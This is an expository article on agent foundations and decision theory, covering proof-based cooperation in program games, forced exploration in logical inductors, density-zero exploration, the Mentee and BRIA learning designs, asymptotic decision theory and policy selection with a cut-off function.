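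Cooper and colleagues extend the result to all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, provided that no program punishes others by failing to halt. Such a program can detect a defection only from a greater simulation depth than the depth where it begins. If the first pirate defects from some depth onwards, the second must usually be deeper to punish it. But the second pirate could start defecting from that greater depth, so the first would usually have to be deeper still. No pair of depth distributions satisfies both requirements indefinitely, so the three pirates cannot sustain full cooperation.

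### What an opponent can predict

FairBot does nothing to prevent proofs of its own choice, and PA proves that two FairBots cooperate. Such a proof would make an agent that compares its actions vulnerable to spurious counterfactuals. FairBot is safe because it never evaluates defection. It only searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none.

An agent that does compare its actions can still cooperate if, as Vladimir_Nesov wanted, it hides only its own choice and keeps "if I cooperate, so does the other" provable. For example, two exact copies with a finite guard have identical code, so PA has a short proof that they return the same action, though not of which one. Each copy can therefore prove that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, while its guard blocks any early proof of its choice. Nesov suggests in a comment that this may be what it means to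 control an event, since the event is unpredictable on its own but predictable once one assumes a particular decision.

An agent that hides its choice can lose a FairBot's cooperation. If the agent's guard is slightly longer than k, PA has no proof of the agent's choice that fits within k symbols, so FairBot_k defects. A guard of 10³⁰⁰ symbols, like the one in Slepnev's design, would rule out cooperation with any FairBot that has a smaller limit.

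A program can also base its cooperation on the conditional alone. Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* examines this rule against a FairBot. Let A now mean that CIMCIC cooperates and B that FairBot does:

1. CIMCIC cooperates only if PA proves A → B. PA can verify any such proof and work out from the code that CIMCIC cooperates, so PA proves A → □A.
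2. From FairBot's code, PA proves □A → B.
3. So PA proves A → B. CIMCIC finds the proof and cooperates, FairBot can prove that it does, and FairBot cooperates too.

The conditional can be proved without first determining whether CIMCIC cooperates. The post presents this as cooperation without Löb's theorem, though its author later added that the constructions may be closer to the theorem than they first seemed. The post also notes a weakness in step 1, which works only if CIMCIC never cooperates for reasons its opponent cannot verify.

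Some of these designs take much more work to predict than others. For the unbounded FairBot and PrudentBot, provability logic reduces each match to a finite calculation, and two members of Barasz's team wrote a program to do it. For FairBot_k, cooperation is easier to predict than defection. Above the threshold, a proof of at most k symbols shows that two copies cooperate, but proving that FairBot_k defects may require showing that its search fails, which can take more than k symbols. An opponent without a proof of defection would have to repeat the whole search.

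An opponent can predict EpsilonFairBot by running it, which takes about 20 runs if the opponent is a copy with ε = 0.05. Cooper and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, since it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent such as a large neural network, but it is easy to run one. But running a program that uses randomness gives only a sample of its behaviour. DefectBot's owner can calculate that EpsilonFairBot will cooperate in 5% of games, but not which ones.

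## Forced exploration in agents that learn about logic

EpsilonFairBot acts at random so that a chain of simulations ends. An agent that learns from experience can also act at random to find out what its neglected actions do. The proof-based agents don't learn from experience. They need a proof of what each action leads to, and in many worlds no such proof is short enough to find before the agent has to act. An agent that can't find a proof in time needs probabilities for logical sentences.

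A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n, written Pₙ, is the inductor's probability for the sentence on that day. A separate process publishes theorems one by one, often long after the market has had to set a price. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with a fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If it priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n, a trader could keep selling these shares and make an average of about 20 cents on each, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The definition restricts only the long run, so the market would still be a logical inductor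 if someone set every price on day 23 to zero.

### The two bills, day after day

The output of a deterministic program is a logical fact, so the market also prices sentences about the agent that consults it. Suppose the agent chooses between the two bills once a day, and A(n) is its action on day n:

```
def A(n):
    v5  = expected utility on day n, given "A(n) = 5"
    v10 = expected utility on day n, given "A(n) = 10"
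    return 5 if v5 > v10, else 10
```

The agent calculates both values from market prices. Its probability of receiving $10 if it takes the ten is the price of "A(n) = 10 and U(n) = 10" divided by the price of "A(n) = 10". If the agent has almost always taken the five, the price of "A(n) = 10" may be a tenth of a cent. The price of the conjunction can then be anywhere from zero to a tenth of a cent, so a tiny mispricing can move the conditional probability anywhere between 0 and 1. If both prices are zero, the ratio is undefined, and Garrabrant and colleagues set it to 1 by convention. The agent then assigns probability 1 to receiving $10 if it takes the ten, and also probability 1 to receiving $0, much as a false assumption implies everything in the proof-based setting.

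Experience does not correct the mistake. Suppose one trader owns most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten, with the bets void if it takes the five. These bets lead the agent to take the five, so the trader loses nothing and can place them again the next day. *What would I do?* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives a similar example in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The agent may go right forever because the market puts the chance of winning on the left near zero. Whether this happens depends on the inductor, and nobody can prove that it never does.

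The problem with only the two bills has an easier solution. If the market has already learned from the code of U that taking the ten yields 10, and its prices respect elementary logic, then the two prices in the ratio are equal and the conditional probability is 1. The example represents worlds where no such proof is found in time.

A little uncertainty about the agent's hardware is not enough either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and believes that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could send it right. It expects that if it went right, it would be insane and other bad things would follow, so it keeps going left. The probabilities conditional on going right are well defined, but they only cover cases where the agent malfunctions, so it has to go right sometimes while its circuits are working.

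### A coin made from self-prediction

The usual repair is ε-exploration, where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01:

```
def A(n):
    if Pₙ("A(n) = 5") < ε: return 5
    if Pₙ("A(n) = 10") < ε: return 10
    return the action with the higher conditional expected utility
```

The first two lines are a chicken rule with "almost certain" in place of "provable". They make the agent behave much as if it tossed a biased coin, although they contain no random number generator.

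Suppose the agent still has the bad belief, so that the last line always returns 5. It then takes the ten only when the second line triggers, which makes "A(n) = 10" true exactly when the market prices it below ε. In effect the sentence asserts that its own price is below ε, like a liar sentence with a number in it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence converges to ε. With ε at one cent:

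1. If the price were half a cent on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying dollars for half a cent.
2. If the price were two cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for two cents.
3. Either trader would make unlimited profits, so the price must approach one cent. It ends up so close that no fast strategy can tell which side it is on.

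Traders in this market must adjust their orders continuously as the price changes, so the market can always settle at some price. The sentence is then true about 1% of the time, because traders could profit from any lasting difference between its price and how often it is true.

So the agent takes the ten about once in a hundred days. Each time, the rich trader's bets count and the trader loses money. Once the market has learned what the ten is worth, the agent takes it on all but about 1% of days, when the first line now makes it take the five. The agent in Garrabrant's example also converges to going left with probability 1 − ε. The threshold also resolves Benson-Tilsen's complaint that a probabilistic chicken rule might leave an action with only an infinitesimal probability, but it puts a number in the code, so exploration is both a safeguard and a tunable parameter.

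Unlike the frequency of heads in repeated coin flips, the frequency of exploration need not converge, according to a reply under Garrabrant's talk. It only has to keep returning arbitrarily close to its target, on the whole sequence of days and on every subsequence that is easy to compute. The agent could explore many days in a row and then go a very long time without exploring.

An observer with enough computing power can compute the price on day n precisely enough to tell whether the rule triggers, but the agent must not be able to do this in advance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat ordinary days as a separate case, and would then learn nothing from its exploration.

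### What ε costs

Suppose traders with the bad belief run out of money after the agent has taken the ten 100 times, and the agent faces the two bills for a million days. If we model exploration as random, with probability ε = 0.01 each day, the 100 trials take about 10,000 days. On 99% of those days the agent takes the five and loses $5 compared with taking the ten, an average loss of $4.95 a day, or $49,500 in total. On the remaining 990,000 days it takes the five 1% of the time, an average loss of 5 cents a day, or another $49,500.

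| ε | Days until the belief is corrected | Loss up to then | Loss afterwards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100,000 | $499,500 | $4,500 | $504,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | $49,500 | $49,500 | $99,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | $4,500 | $499,500 | $504,000 |

The best ε in this model is the square root of the ratio of trials needed to days. Here that is 0.01, and setting it ten times too high or too low makes the loss about five times as large. The designer usually knows neither number. The number of trials needed depends on how much money the misguided traders have, and the bounds on how fast logical inductors learn are poor. A proof limit is easier to set, because setting it too high only wastes time, while setting ε too high loses money every day.

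Someone at the talk suggested that it was awful to need such a rule to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant agreed, but called exploration the best method available at the time for dealing with spurious counterfactuals.

### Letting ε shrink

A natural improvement is to explore less as the agent learns. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, sets two conditions. The probability of exploring should approach zero, so that the agent approaches optimal behaviour. The total amount of exploration should still be infinite, so that a trader who keeps making bad bets eventually goes broke.

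An exploration probability of 2⁻ⁿ on day n shrinks too fast. The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … is 1, so the agent explores only about once, and a rich trader can afford the loss. A probability of 1/n can also shrink too fast, even though 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. If the important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the exploration probabilities on those days are again ½, ¼, ⅛, …, and a trader who makes bad bets only on those days loses a limited amount.

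Traders can even stop the rule from triggering. A reply under Garrabrant's talk describes how three of them might do this on a sparse set of days:

- A rich trader holds the conditional value of going left at zero.
- A second trader buys shares in "the agent goes left" and keeps their price just above the threshold, so the agent does not explore. The shares turn out worthless, but each costs only about 1/n, and on sparse days these costs have a finite sum.
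- A third trader keeps the value of going right slightly above zero, so the agent goes right.

With a constant ε of 0.01, the second trader would lose about a cent per share every day and eventually run out of money. If ε shrinks to zero at any rate that is quick to compute, some set of days is sparse enough for the scheme to work.

The remedy is to protect every such set separately. All traders in the market are fast, so they can pick out only sets of days that a fast program can identify. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the kth day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k, and the agent's probability of exploring is the sum of the contributions from all sets that contain the current day.

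For example, suppose the set of all days has weight ½, the set {2, 4, 8, …} has weight ¼, and the other sets are ignored. On day 1,023, the probability of exploring is ½ × 1/1,023, or about 0.05%. Day 1,024 is also the tenth day in the second set, which adds ¼ × 1/10, so the probability is about 2.55%.

The contributions within each set add up to p(X) × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which is infinite. But the probability of exploring on day n still goes to zero, because a finite number of sets have almost all of the total weight and each set's contribution shrinks. The proportion of days on which the agent explores also goes to zero, so this is called exploration of density zero.

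Instead of choosing ε, the designer has to choose a weight for every fast program. These weights don't affect the limit, but they matter a great deal before it. If a set has weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, its own contributions add up to one expected exploration only after a number of days that is more than 455,000 digits long. So an important decision that recurs in an unusual pattern could, in practice, go wrong forever.

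*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* identified a gap in the obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often. If the agent explored only finitely often, a trader could profit by selling shares in "the agent will explore". But when information about whether the agent explored reaches the market very late, this trader may run up unlimited debts while waiting. If the trader limits its debts, it has to skip so many days that its total profit may stay finite. The author later marked the problem as resolved under the extra assumption that, on some easily computed subsequence of days, the result of each day's exploration arrives by about the next day in the subsequence.

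### Copies that explore separately

Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action habitually. The difference matters in Newcomb's problem, which cousin_it used to object to random steps. If the copies of the agent don't share their randomness, the agent roughly follows causal decision theory, which counts only an action's physical effects and therefore favors taking both boxes.

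Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and each program departs from its habit 1% of the time. These are the average payoffs the agent observes:

| How the copies explore | Agent's habit | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Independently | One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Together | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

With independent exploration, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the agent usually does, so it learns to take both and gets about $11,000. With shared exploration, it learns to take one box and gets nearly the full million, but the shared coin reveals where its copies are. One reader replied that every physical agent has some uncorrelated randomness. Slepnev answered that proof-based agents can cope with randomness in the world, but that he objected to relying on it to eliminate spurious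 proofs.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested using randomness only inside the proofs. The agent would imagine that each agent in the world has a small, independent chance p of being replaced by one that acts at random, and would take the limit of the conditional probabilities as p goes to zero. The reader calculated that taking one box would then yield the million with probability close to 1. Slepnev replied that this works only if a replacement always affects both calls to A, which he considered too strong an assumption. He seems to be right, because if the replacements are independent and a random agent picks each action half the time, the box is full with probability p/2 when a replacement leads to a one-box choice.

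The diagonal trigger avoids part of the dilemma. It is part of the agent's deterministic code, so a predictor that runs that code with the same market prices also reproduces the exploration. The agent and predictor therefore explore together, and no one has to specify where the agent's copies are.

Forced exploration does not help against a predictor that has only the market's information. Suppose the world pays the value of the bill plus $100 times the market's probability that the agent takes the five. An agent that habitually takes the five gets about $5 + $99 = $104. When it explores by taking the ten, the market's probability for the five is still 99%, so it gets $109. The ten looks better by $5, so the agent starts taking it habitually. The market's probability for the five then falls to 1%, and the agent gets $11. The agent has correctly learned the effect of a surprise, but it loses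 $93 a day as a result. A predictor that could foresee each exploration would not cause this problem, because the agent would earn the bonus when it explored by taking the five and lose it when it explored by taking the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday version, in which a security guard steals as an experiment. An employer who is good at judging character may not foresee a one-off theft, so stealing looks profitable, but nobody would hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

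One response is to make the exploration predictable to others. *Predictable Exploration* says this works in problems like Newcomb's, where the agent only has to learn that predictably doing something is good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, predictable cooperation encourages the other player to defect, so the agent would probably learn to defect too. The post therefore suggests exploring over policies, such as rules for responding to the other player's expected action, instead of over single actions. Neither change helps in problems where exploration itself is penalized, such as Troll Bridge.

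### Worlds with traps

Exploration also works only if the agent survives its experiments. Suppose one action destroys the agent, and the agent tries it with some independent probability each day. If that probability is always 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 days is about 0.004%. If it is 1/n on day n, starting from day 2, the chance of surviving N days is 1/N, which approaches zero. If it is 2⁻ⁿ, the agent has a 29% chance of surviving forever but explores too little to correct a bad belief. The misguided traders go bankrupt because the exploration probabilities sum to infinity, but an infinite sum also makes the agent's destruction certain. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges this conflict and says that its method suits actions with short-term effects.

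Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that cleverer exploration does not remove the danger. They consider agents that receive rewards between 0 and 1 and cannot rule out any computable environment. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is modest because even an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

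The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches that of maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which they call incapacitated. The proof runs as follows:

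1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times in a situation that keeps recurring.
2. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one up to the next try and then pays the maximal reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it forever passes up a heaven that is one try away, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
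4. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recurring situation. If one of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 5,000 tries is below 1%.

Simple ε-exploration is not covered by the theorem because it is not asymptotically optimal in all these environments. Cohen and colleagues note that exploring with probability 1/t at step t can miss effects that appear only very rarely, the same weakness the market has on sparse sets of days. But the survival figures above apply directly to simple ε-exploration.

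One reply is that agents in an orderly world need not try every action. A commenter on Garrabrant's talk observes that people work out the consequences of many actions without trying them, because they assume that the world follows simple rules. An agent that cannot assume this has to accept some failures in order to learn. The rich trader's bets show that a logical inductor alone does not provide a strong enough version of this assumption.

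An agent could also explore only when it expects to gain by doing so. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The risky one either gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it on day 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent then stops exploring, and may miss a better action forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what thorough exploration leads to. But this approach depends on having sensible beliefs about untried actions, and the agent with the two bills needed exploration because it had no such beliefs.

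Their proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information the agent expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, if rewards far in the future count for little. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that give a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

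Mentee can still destroy itself by generalizing badly when it acts on its own judgement. It also has an exploration constant that someone has to set. If the mentor never takes the ten, the agent gets no evidence about what the ten is worth.

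## Replacing random exploration with bids and budgets

An agent with no mentor can still have a reason to try the ten. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), which tries an action because some simple program predicts a higher reward for it than the agent currently expects. The agent stops following the program only after the rewards have fallen short of its predictions often enough.

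### Promises and records

On each day t the agent faces a set of options, takes one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1, which it estimates beforehand as eₜ. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward pₜ. The theory never assigns a reward to an option the agent did not take, so it contains no statements like "if I take the ten, I get 0".

The agent is a BRIA for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

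1. It does not overestimate. For every positive margin, the average of eₜ − rₜ over all days so far eventually stays below that margin.
2. It covers every hypothesis in the class. The agent rejects a hypothesis on day t if pₜ > eₜ. If it does so on infinitely many days, it needs tests to justify this. A test is a day on which the agent took the recommended option. The sum of rₜ − pₜ over the tests is the hypothesis's record, and on the days of rejection the record must go to minus infinity.

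In the example of the two bills, with $10 as the maximum reward, an agent that always takes the five and estimates $5 meets the first condition. But if the class contains a hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises $10, the agent rejects it every day. No series of tests can justify this, because the ten always pays exactly $10 and the hypothesis's record stays at zero. So a BRIA must estimate at least $10 on all but finitely many days. Since it does not overestimate, it must also earn $10 on average, so it must take the ten on all but a vanishing share of days.

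The general theorem has the same proof. Suppose a program in the class can pick out an option each day and compute a reward that the agent gets whenever it takes that option. Then in the long run a BRIA earns at least that reward on average. In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, the agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it takes only the opaque box, so a BRIA learns to take only that box.

The theorem also covers a world that diagonalizes against the agent. One option always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent can't both know the two rewards and choose the larger, because the second option is worth 1 only if the agent doesn't choose it and 0 if it does. A BRIA gets 0 every time it takes the second option, and settles on the first.

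### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to compute a BRIA by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis has a budget.

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance, which may depend on the day and on its position in the list of hypotheses.

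Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, but the average amount the agent hands out per day, across all hypotheses, must approach zero.

These rules guarantee both conditions. No hypothesis can bid more than its budget, so no budget falls below zero. The winners' losses from overbidding must therefore come out of the allowances, whose average tends to zero, so the agent does not overestimate. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis's budget that day is too small to cover its full promise. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited total allowance in tests, so its record goes to minus infinity.

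This example uses three hypotheses with invented budgets. "Ten" recommends the ten and promises $10. "Five" recommends the five and promises $5. "Decoy" recommends the five but promises $9, and it starts with the largest budget. Each hypothesis receives an allowance of $3 on day 1, $3/2 on day 2, $3/3 on day 3 and so on.

| Day | Decoy: budget, bid | Five: budget, bid | Ten: budget, bid | The agent takes |
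|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.00, $9.00 | $5.00, $5.00 | $3.00, $3.00 | the five |
| 2 | $11.00, $9.00 | $8.00, $5.00 | $6.00, $6.00 | the five |
| 3 | $8.50, $8.50 | $9.50, $5.00 | $7.50, $7.50 | the five |
| 4 | $6.00, $6.00 | $10.50, $5.00 | $8.50, $8.50 | the ten |
| 5 | $6.75, $6.75 | $11.25, $5.00 | $10.75, $10.00 | the ten |

On day 1, Decoy pays $9 and receives only $5. By day 4, it can no longer outbid Ten, which pays $8.50 and receives $10. From day 5 on, Ten bids its full $10 every day and breaks even, and Decoy never promises enough to beat it.

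The rich trader in a logical inductor could, at no cost, keep the agent from taking the ten. A hypothesis in the auction can bet only on options it recommends, so it has to win the auction and pay for the win each time it keeps the agent from taking the ten.

If Decoy had promised $10, it could sometimes have tied with Ten and won. Each win would have cost it $5, and its allowance over a million days is about $43, so it could have afforded only about ten wins. With ε = 0.01, an exploring agent takes the $5 about 10,000 times in the same period. Real classes contain many more than three hypotheses, though, and each can waste its own allowance.

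### What takes the place of ε

The designer now must choose the starting budgets, the allowances, the class of hypotheses and their order. The theorems hold for every choice that meets the requirements, including a finite total for the starting budgets, but how soon the agent behaves well depends on the choice.

Oesterheld and colleagues start every budget at zero and give 1/(n·i²) as an example allowance for hypothesis i on day n. In dollars, that is $10/(n·i²). Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the five and promises $5, and only one hypothesis, further down, recommends the ten. The lower one can win once it has saved more than $5. The table compares this schedule with a more generous one, $10/(√n·i²), which also meets the requirements.

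| Position of the hypothesis that recommends the ten | Days of saving, with 1/n | Days of saving, with 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,674 | 22 |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 660 |

The allowances limit how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards. Over a million days, this limit is about $237 for the first schedule and about $33,000 for the second, more generous one. The designer therefore faces much the same trade-off as with ε, since larger allowances bring good options to the top sooner but subsidize bad ones for longer. However, a constant ε loses the same amount every day forever, while under any admissible schedule the average loss from overbidding goes to zero. Density-zero exploration also removes the permanent loss, but its weights on fast programs have the same drawback as positions on this list, which is that a good rule that comes late may be useless for longer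 than anyone can wait.

A larger class of hypotheses gives stronger guarantees, but the agent must always have slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. A diagonal argument proves this. If a hypothesis in the class could compute what the agent does, another could recommend an option the agent doesn't choose each day and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis and would have no grounds to reject it. Therefore, if there are infinitely many days on which the agent has at least two options and estimates less than the maximum reward, no program in the class can predict all of its choices and estimates. This limit follows from the definition of rationality, so it doesn't require a chicken rule. An observer with more computing time can still predict everything by running the auction, which contains no random step.

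The auction also doesn't remove the danger of experiments. If some hypothesis promises the maximum reward for pressing a button that destroys the agent, the agent will press it as soon as that hypothesis wins. The criterion also, by design, counts only the reward from the present decision. Auctioning plans with several steps is harder. Suppose a plan leads to a coin toss and then pays $16 or $4, so it is worth $10 beforehand. If a rival may buy the plan for slightly over $10 after seeing the toss, the first bidder gets about $10 when the coin lands well and $4 when it doesn't. That averages about $7, so the first bidder should bid no more than that.

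### Lotteries, biased tests and regret

A BRIA also learns how much a gamble is worth. If an option gives random rewards, drawn independently, and a hypothesis can compute their means, then with probability 1 the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as the average of those means.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences that only look random. Suppose that on day t, one option gives a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and the other gives a known reward x. Assume that no program with the agent's computing power can select days on which the digits' average differs from ½. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 then gains about 0.01 per test, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The agent learns to take the digit when x is below ½ and the known reward when x is above ½. It may choose badly on the first few thousand digits, because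 the theory only constrains long-run behavior.

The agent needs promises because its tests can be biased, so the rule that has earned the most per test may not be the best one. Suppose the agent is offered 0.3 and 0.4 on some days, and 0.6 and 0.9 on others. If it tests "take the larger number" only on the poor days and "take the smaller number" only on the rich days, the better rule averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. With promises, "take the larger number" can promise 0.9 on the rich days, and the agent has to test it on those days or match its promise.

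Random testing would also remove the bias, and the usual theory of learning from repeated choices relies on it. In that theory, the goal is low regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues choose not to require randomization, partly because a theory of choice shouldn't depend on whether the agent has a source of randomness. They also show that low regret can be the wrong goal. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 is worth ¼ + p/2, and option 2 is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns ¾ and has a regret of ¼. An agent that always takes option 2 earns ¼ and has no regret. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, so a defender of taking both boxes might accept the result, but it is strange to rate the agent that earns less as the better one.

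### Almost any outcome in a game

When two BRIAs play a game against each other every day, the theory only weakly constrains the long-run outcome. Each will average at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the program games (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), the maximin payoff is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their folk theorem that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs converges to that mixture or to one arbitrarily close to it.

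The players could therefore both cooperate every day, or both defect on 99% of days and both cooperate on the other 1%. They could also both cooperate on 40% of days and let the first player exploit the second on the other 60%, which gives the first player an average payoff of 3.6 and the second 1.2.

The proof shows that the outcome depends heavily on when agents test hypotheses. Suppose both agents cooperate on 90% of days and always estimate that they will earn 2, which is less than they earn on average. On the remaining days, one agent tests hypotheses while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 gets 1 on each test, so its record falls by 3. Even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 3 gets 0 on each test, although its promise would have held on 90% of days. The agent can choose when to test, so those days do not count. Both agents satisfy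 the criterion and have no reason to change.

In this proof the agents choose the testing days with shared randomness, though a pseudorandom sequence would also work. The proof constructs the agents to fit the desired outcome, and does not show that an auction with ordinary budgets would produce that outcome. Knowing only that two agents are BRIAs is enough to predict a lower limit on their payoffs, but predicting whether they cooperate requires knowing how each of them schedules its tests. The paper leaves open whether the agents' frequencies of play must settle into any of the standard equilibria of game theory.

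### Asymptotic decision theory

An older design, asymptotic decision theory (ADT), also uses optimism instead of exploration steps. Alex Appel published an improved account of it in September 2018. An ADT agent has a logical inductor and a finite list of "embedders". An embedder takes a strategy and returns a payoff, so it is a guess about all the places where the agent's choice enters the world.

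1. The agent plugs itself into each embedder. If the result differs from the payoff it really expects by more than a small tolerance, it discards the embedder. This is the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff.
3. It picks the embedder whose best strategy promises the most, and plays that strategy.

If an embedder predicts $1,000 for taking the five, the agent takes the five, gets $5, and eventually drops the embedder. The list of embedders has to be finite, because an optimistic agent could keep testing an infinite list forever. For every n, an infinite list could include an embedder in which a painful button starts giving rewards on the nth press, and some of these embedders would remain however many times the agent pressed it. The auction can handle infinitely many hypotheses because each disappointing result uses up some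 of a bidder's budget.

According to *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, ADT's main success is on Agent Simulates Predictor, the weak-predictor problem. Plugging in "always take one box" changes the prediction along with the choice, so the agent sees that this strategy earns the million.

The game of chicken causes trouble. Two drivers head towards each other. Swerving pays 0.8, going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash pays 0. Appel had conjectured that ADT would do as well in the long run as the best strategy for the true embedder, and the follow-up *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) gives this game as a counterexample. Two identical ADT agents consider two embedders:

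- The "copy" embedder gives both drivers the chosen strategy. Its best strategy is to swerve 90% of the time, which pays 0.81.
- The "delusion" embedder changes only one driver's strategy and leaves the other as a normal ADT agent. Going straight then pays as much as the other driver's probability of swerving.

Both embedders pass the reality filter because they give the same prediction for what happens when an ADT agent meets its copy. The agents end up using "copy" about 90% of the time. The probability of swerving is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so "delusion" also predicts 0.81. But the agents always use "delusion" at the same time, and then they crash. Their real average is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

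*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* suggests checking each embedder against the policy that the agent finally selects, but says this might turn ADT back into an ordinary agent based on a logical inductor. Appel's repair adds a second filter, which compares the payoff an embedder predicts for a strategy with the payoff the inductor expects if the agent chooses that strategy. The filter gives little weight to strategies the agent is unlikely to choose. The "Delusion" embedder fails this filter because the agent crashes whenever it follows that embedder's advice. Appel proves that, with this filter, the agent's average shortfall goes to zero if the list contains an embedder that describes the true environment and passes both filters, and if the inductor's errors about payoffs average out.

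The repaired design still depends on how fast the tolerance of its filters shrinks, and nobody knows how to set that rate. If the agent adds one new embedder a day, the tolerance has to shrink faster than 1/t for the proof to work. If it shrinks too fast, the agent discards the true environment as well. Appel considers this the largest obstacle and suspects that the safe rate might be too slow for any program to compute.

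## Choosing a policy early, with a cut-off function

An ADT agent evaluates whole strategies, but someone has to supply its list of embedders. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Abram Demski posted in December 2017, describes an agent that doesn't need the list. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the later prices. The early prices replace the embedders. They are set before the inductor has determined how the rest of the world will behave, so they can still represent a predictor's behaviour as depending on the policy.

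### Two runs of one market

An agent facing problem n has time to run the market to stage n, its nth day of trading. The cut-off function f(n) sets a much earlier stage, such as log n, at which the agent chooses its policy. A policy here is a program that reads the prices Pₙ and returns an action. With Πₙ for the set of candidate policies and m for f(n), the design is:

```
best(n)   = the p in Πₙ with the highest
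            E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
policy(n) = a random member of Πₙ, if explore(n)
            best(n), otherwise
A(n)      = policy(n) applied to Pₙ
```

E_m is the expected value according to the prices at stage m. One candidate policy is "take the action with the highest expected utility according to Pₙ", so the agent can still choose to act like an ordinary agent with an inductor. Another is "take only the opaque box, whatever the prices are".

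If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, the agent chooses its policy for problem 1,500,000 at stage 20. At that stage the market may not trade sentences long enough to mention that number. The formula therefore leaves the problem number x unknown and estimates each policy's utility across all problems with the same cut-off stage, which are problems 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The chosen policy can still read the true n when it runs.

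The design still includes exploration, as a diagonal trigger aimed at the market at stage m. That market cannot predict when the agent will explore, but a program that runs the market well past stage m can. The agent therefore learns what a policy leads to when others expect it to follow that policy, which it could not learn from ordinary exploration.

The set Πₙ has to grow so that it eventually includes the best policy, and its growth rate is a second tunable parameter. If it grows too fast, most of the candidates are new, the market's estimates of them are poor, and the candidate with the highest estimate is probably overrated. Demski argues that slow growth prevents this, because a trader could then profit by betting that the top-rated policies will do worse than estimated. Demski does not calculate how slow the growth has to be.

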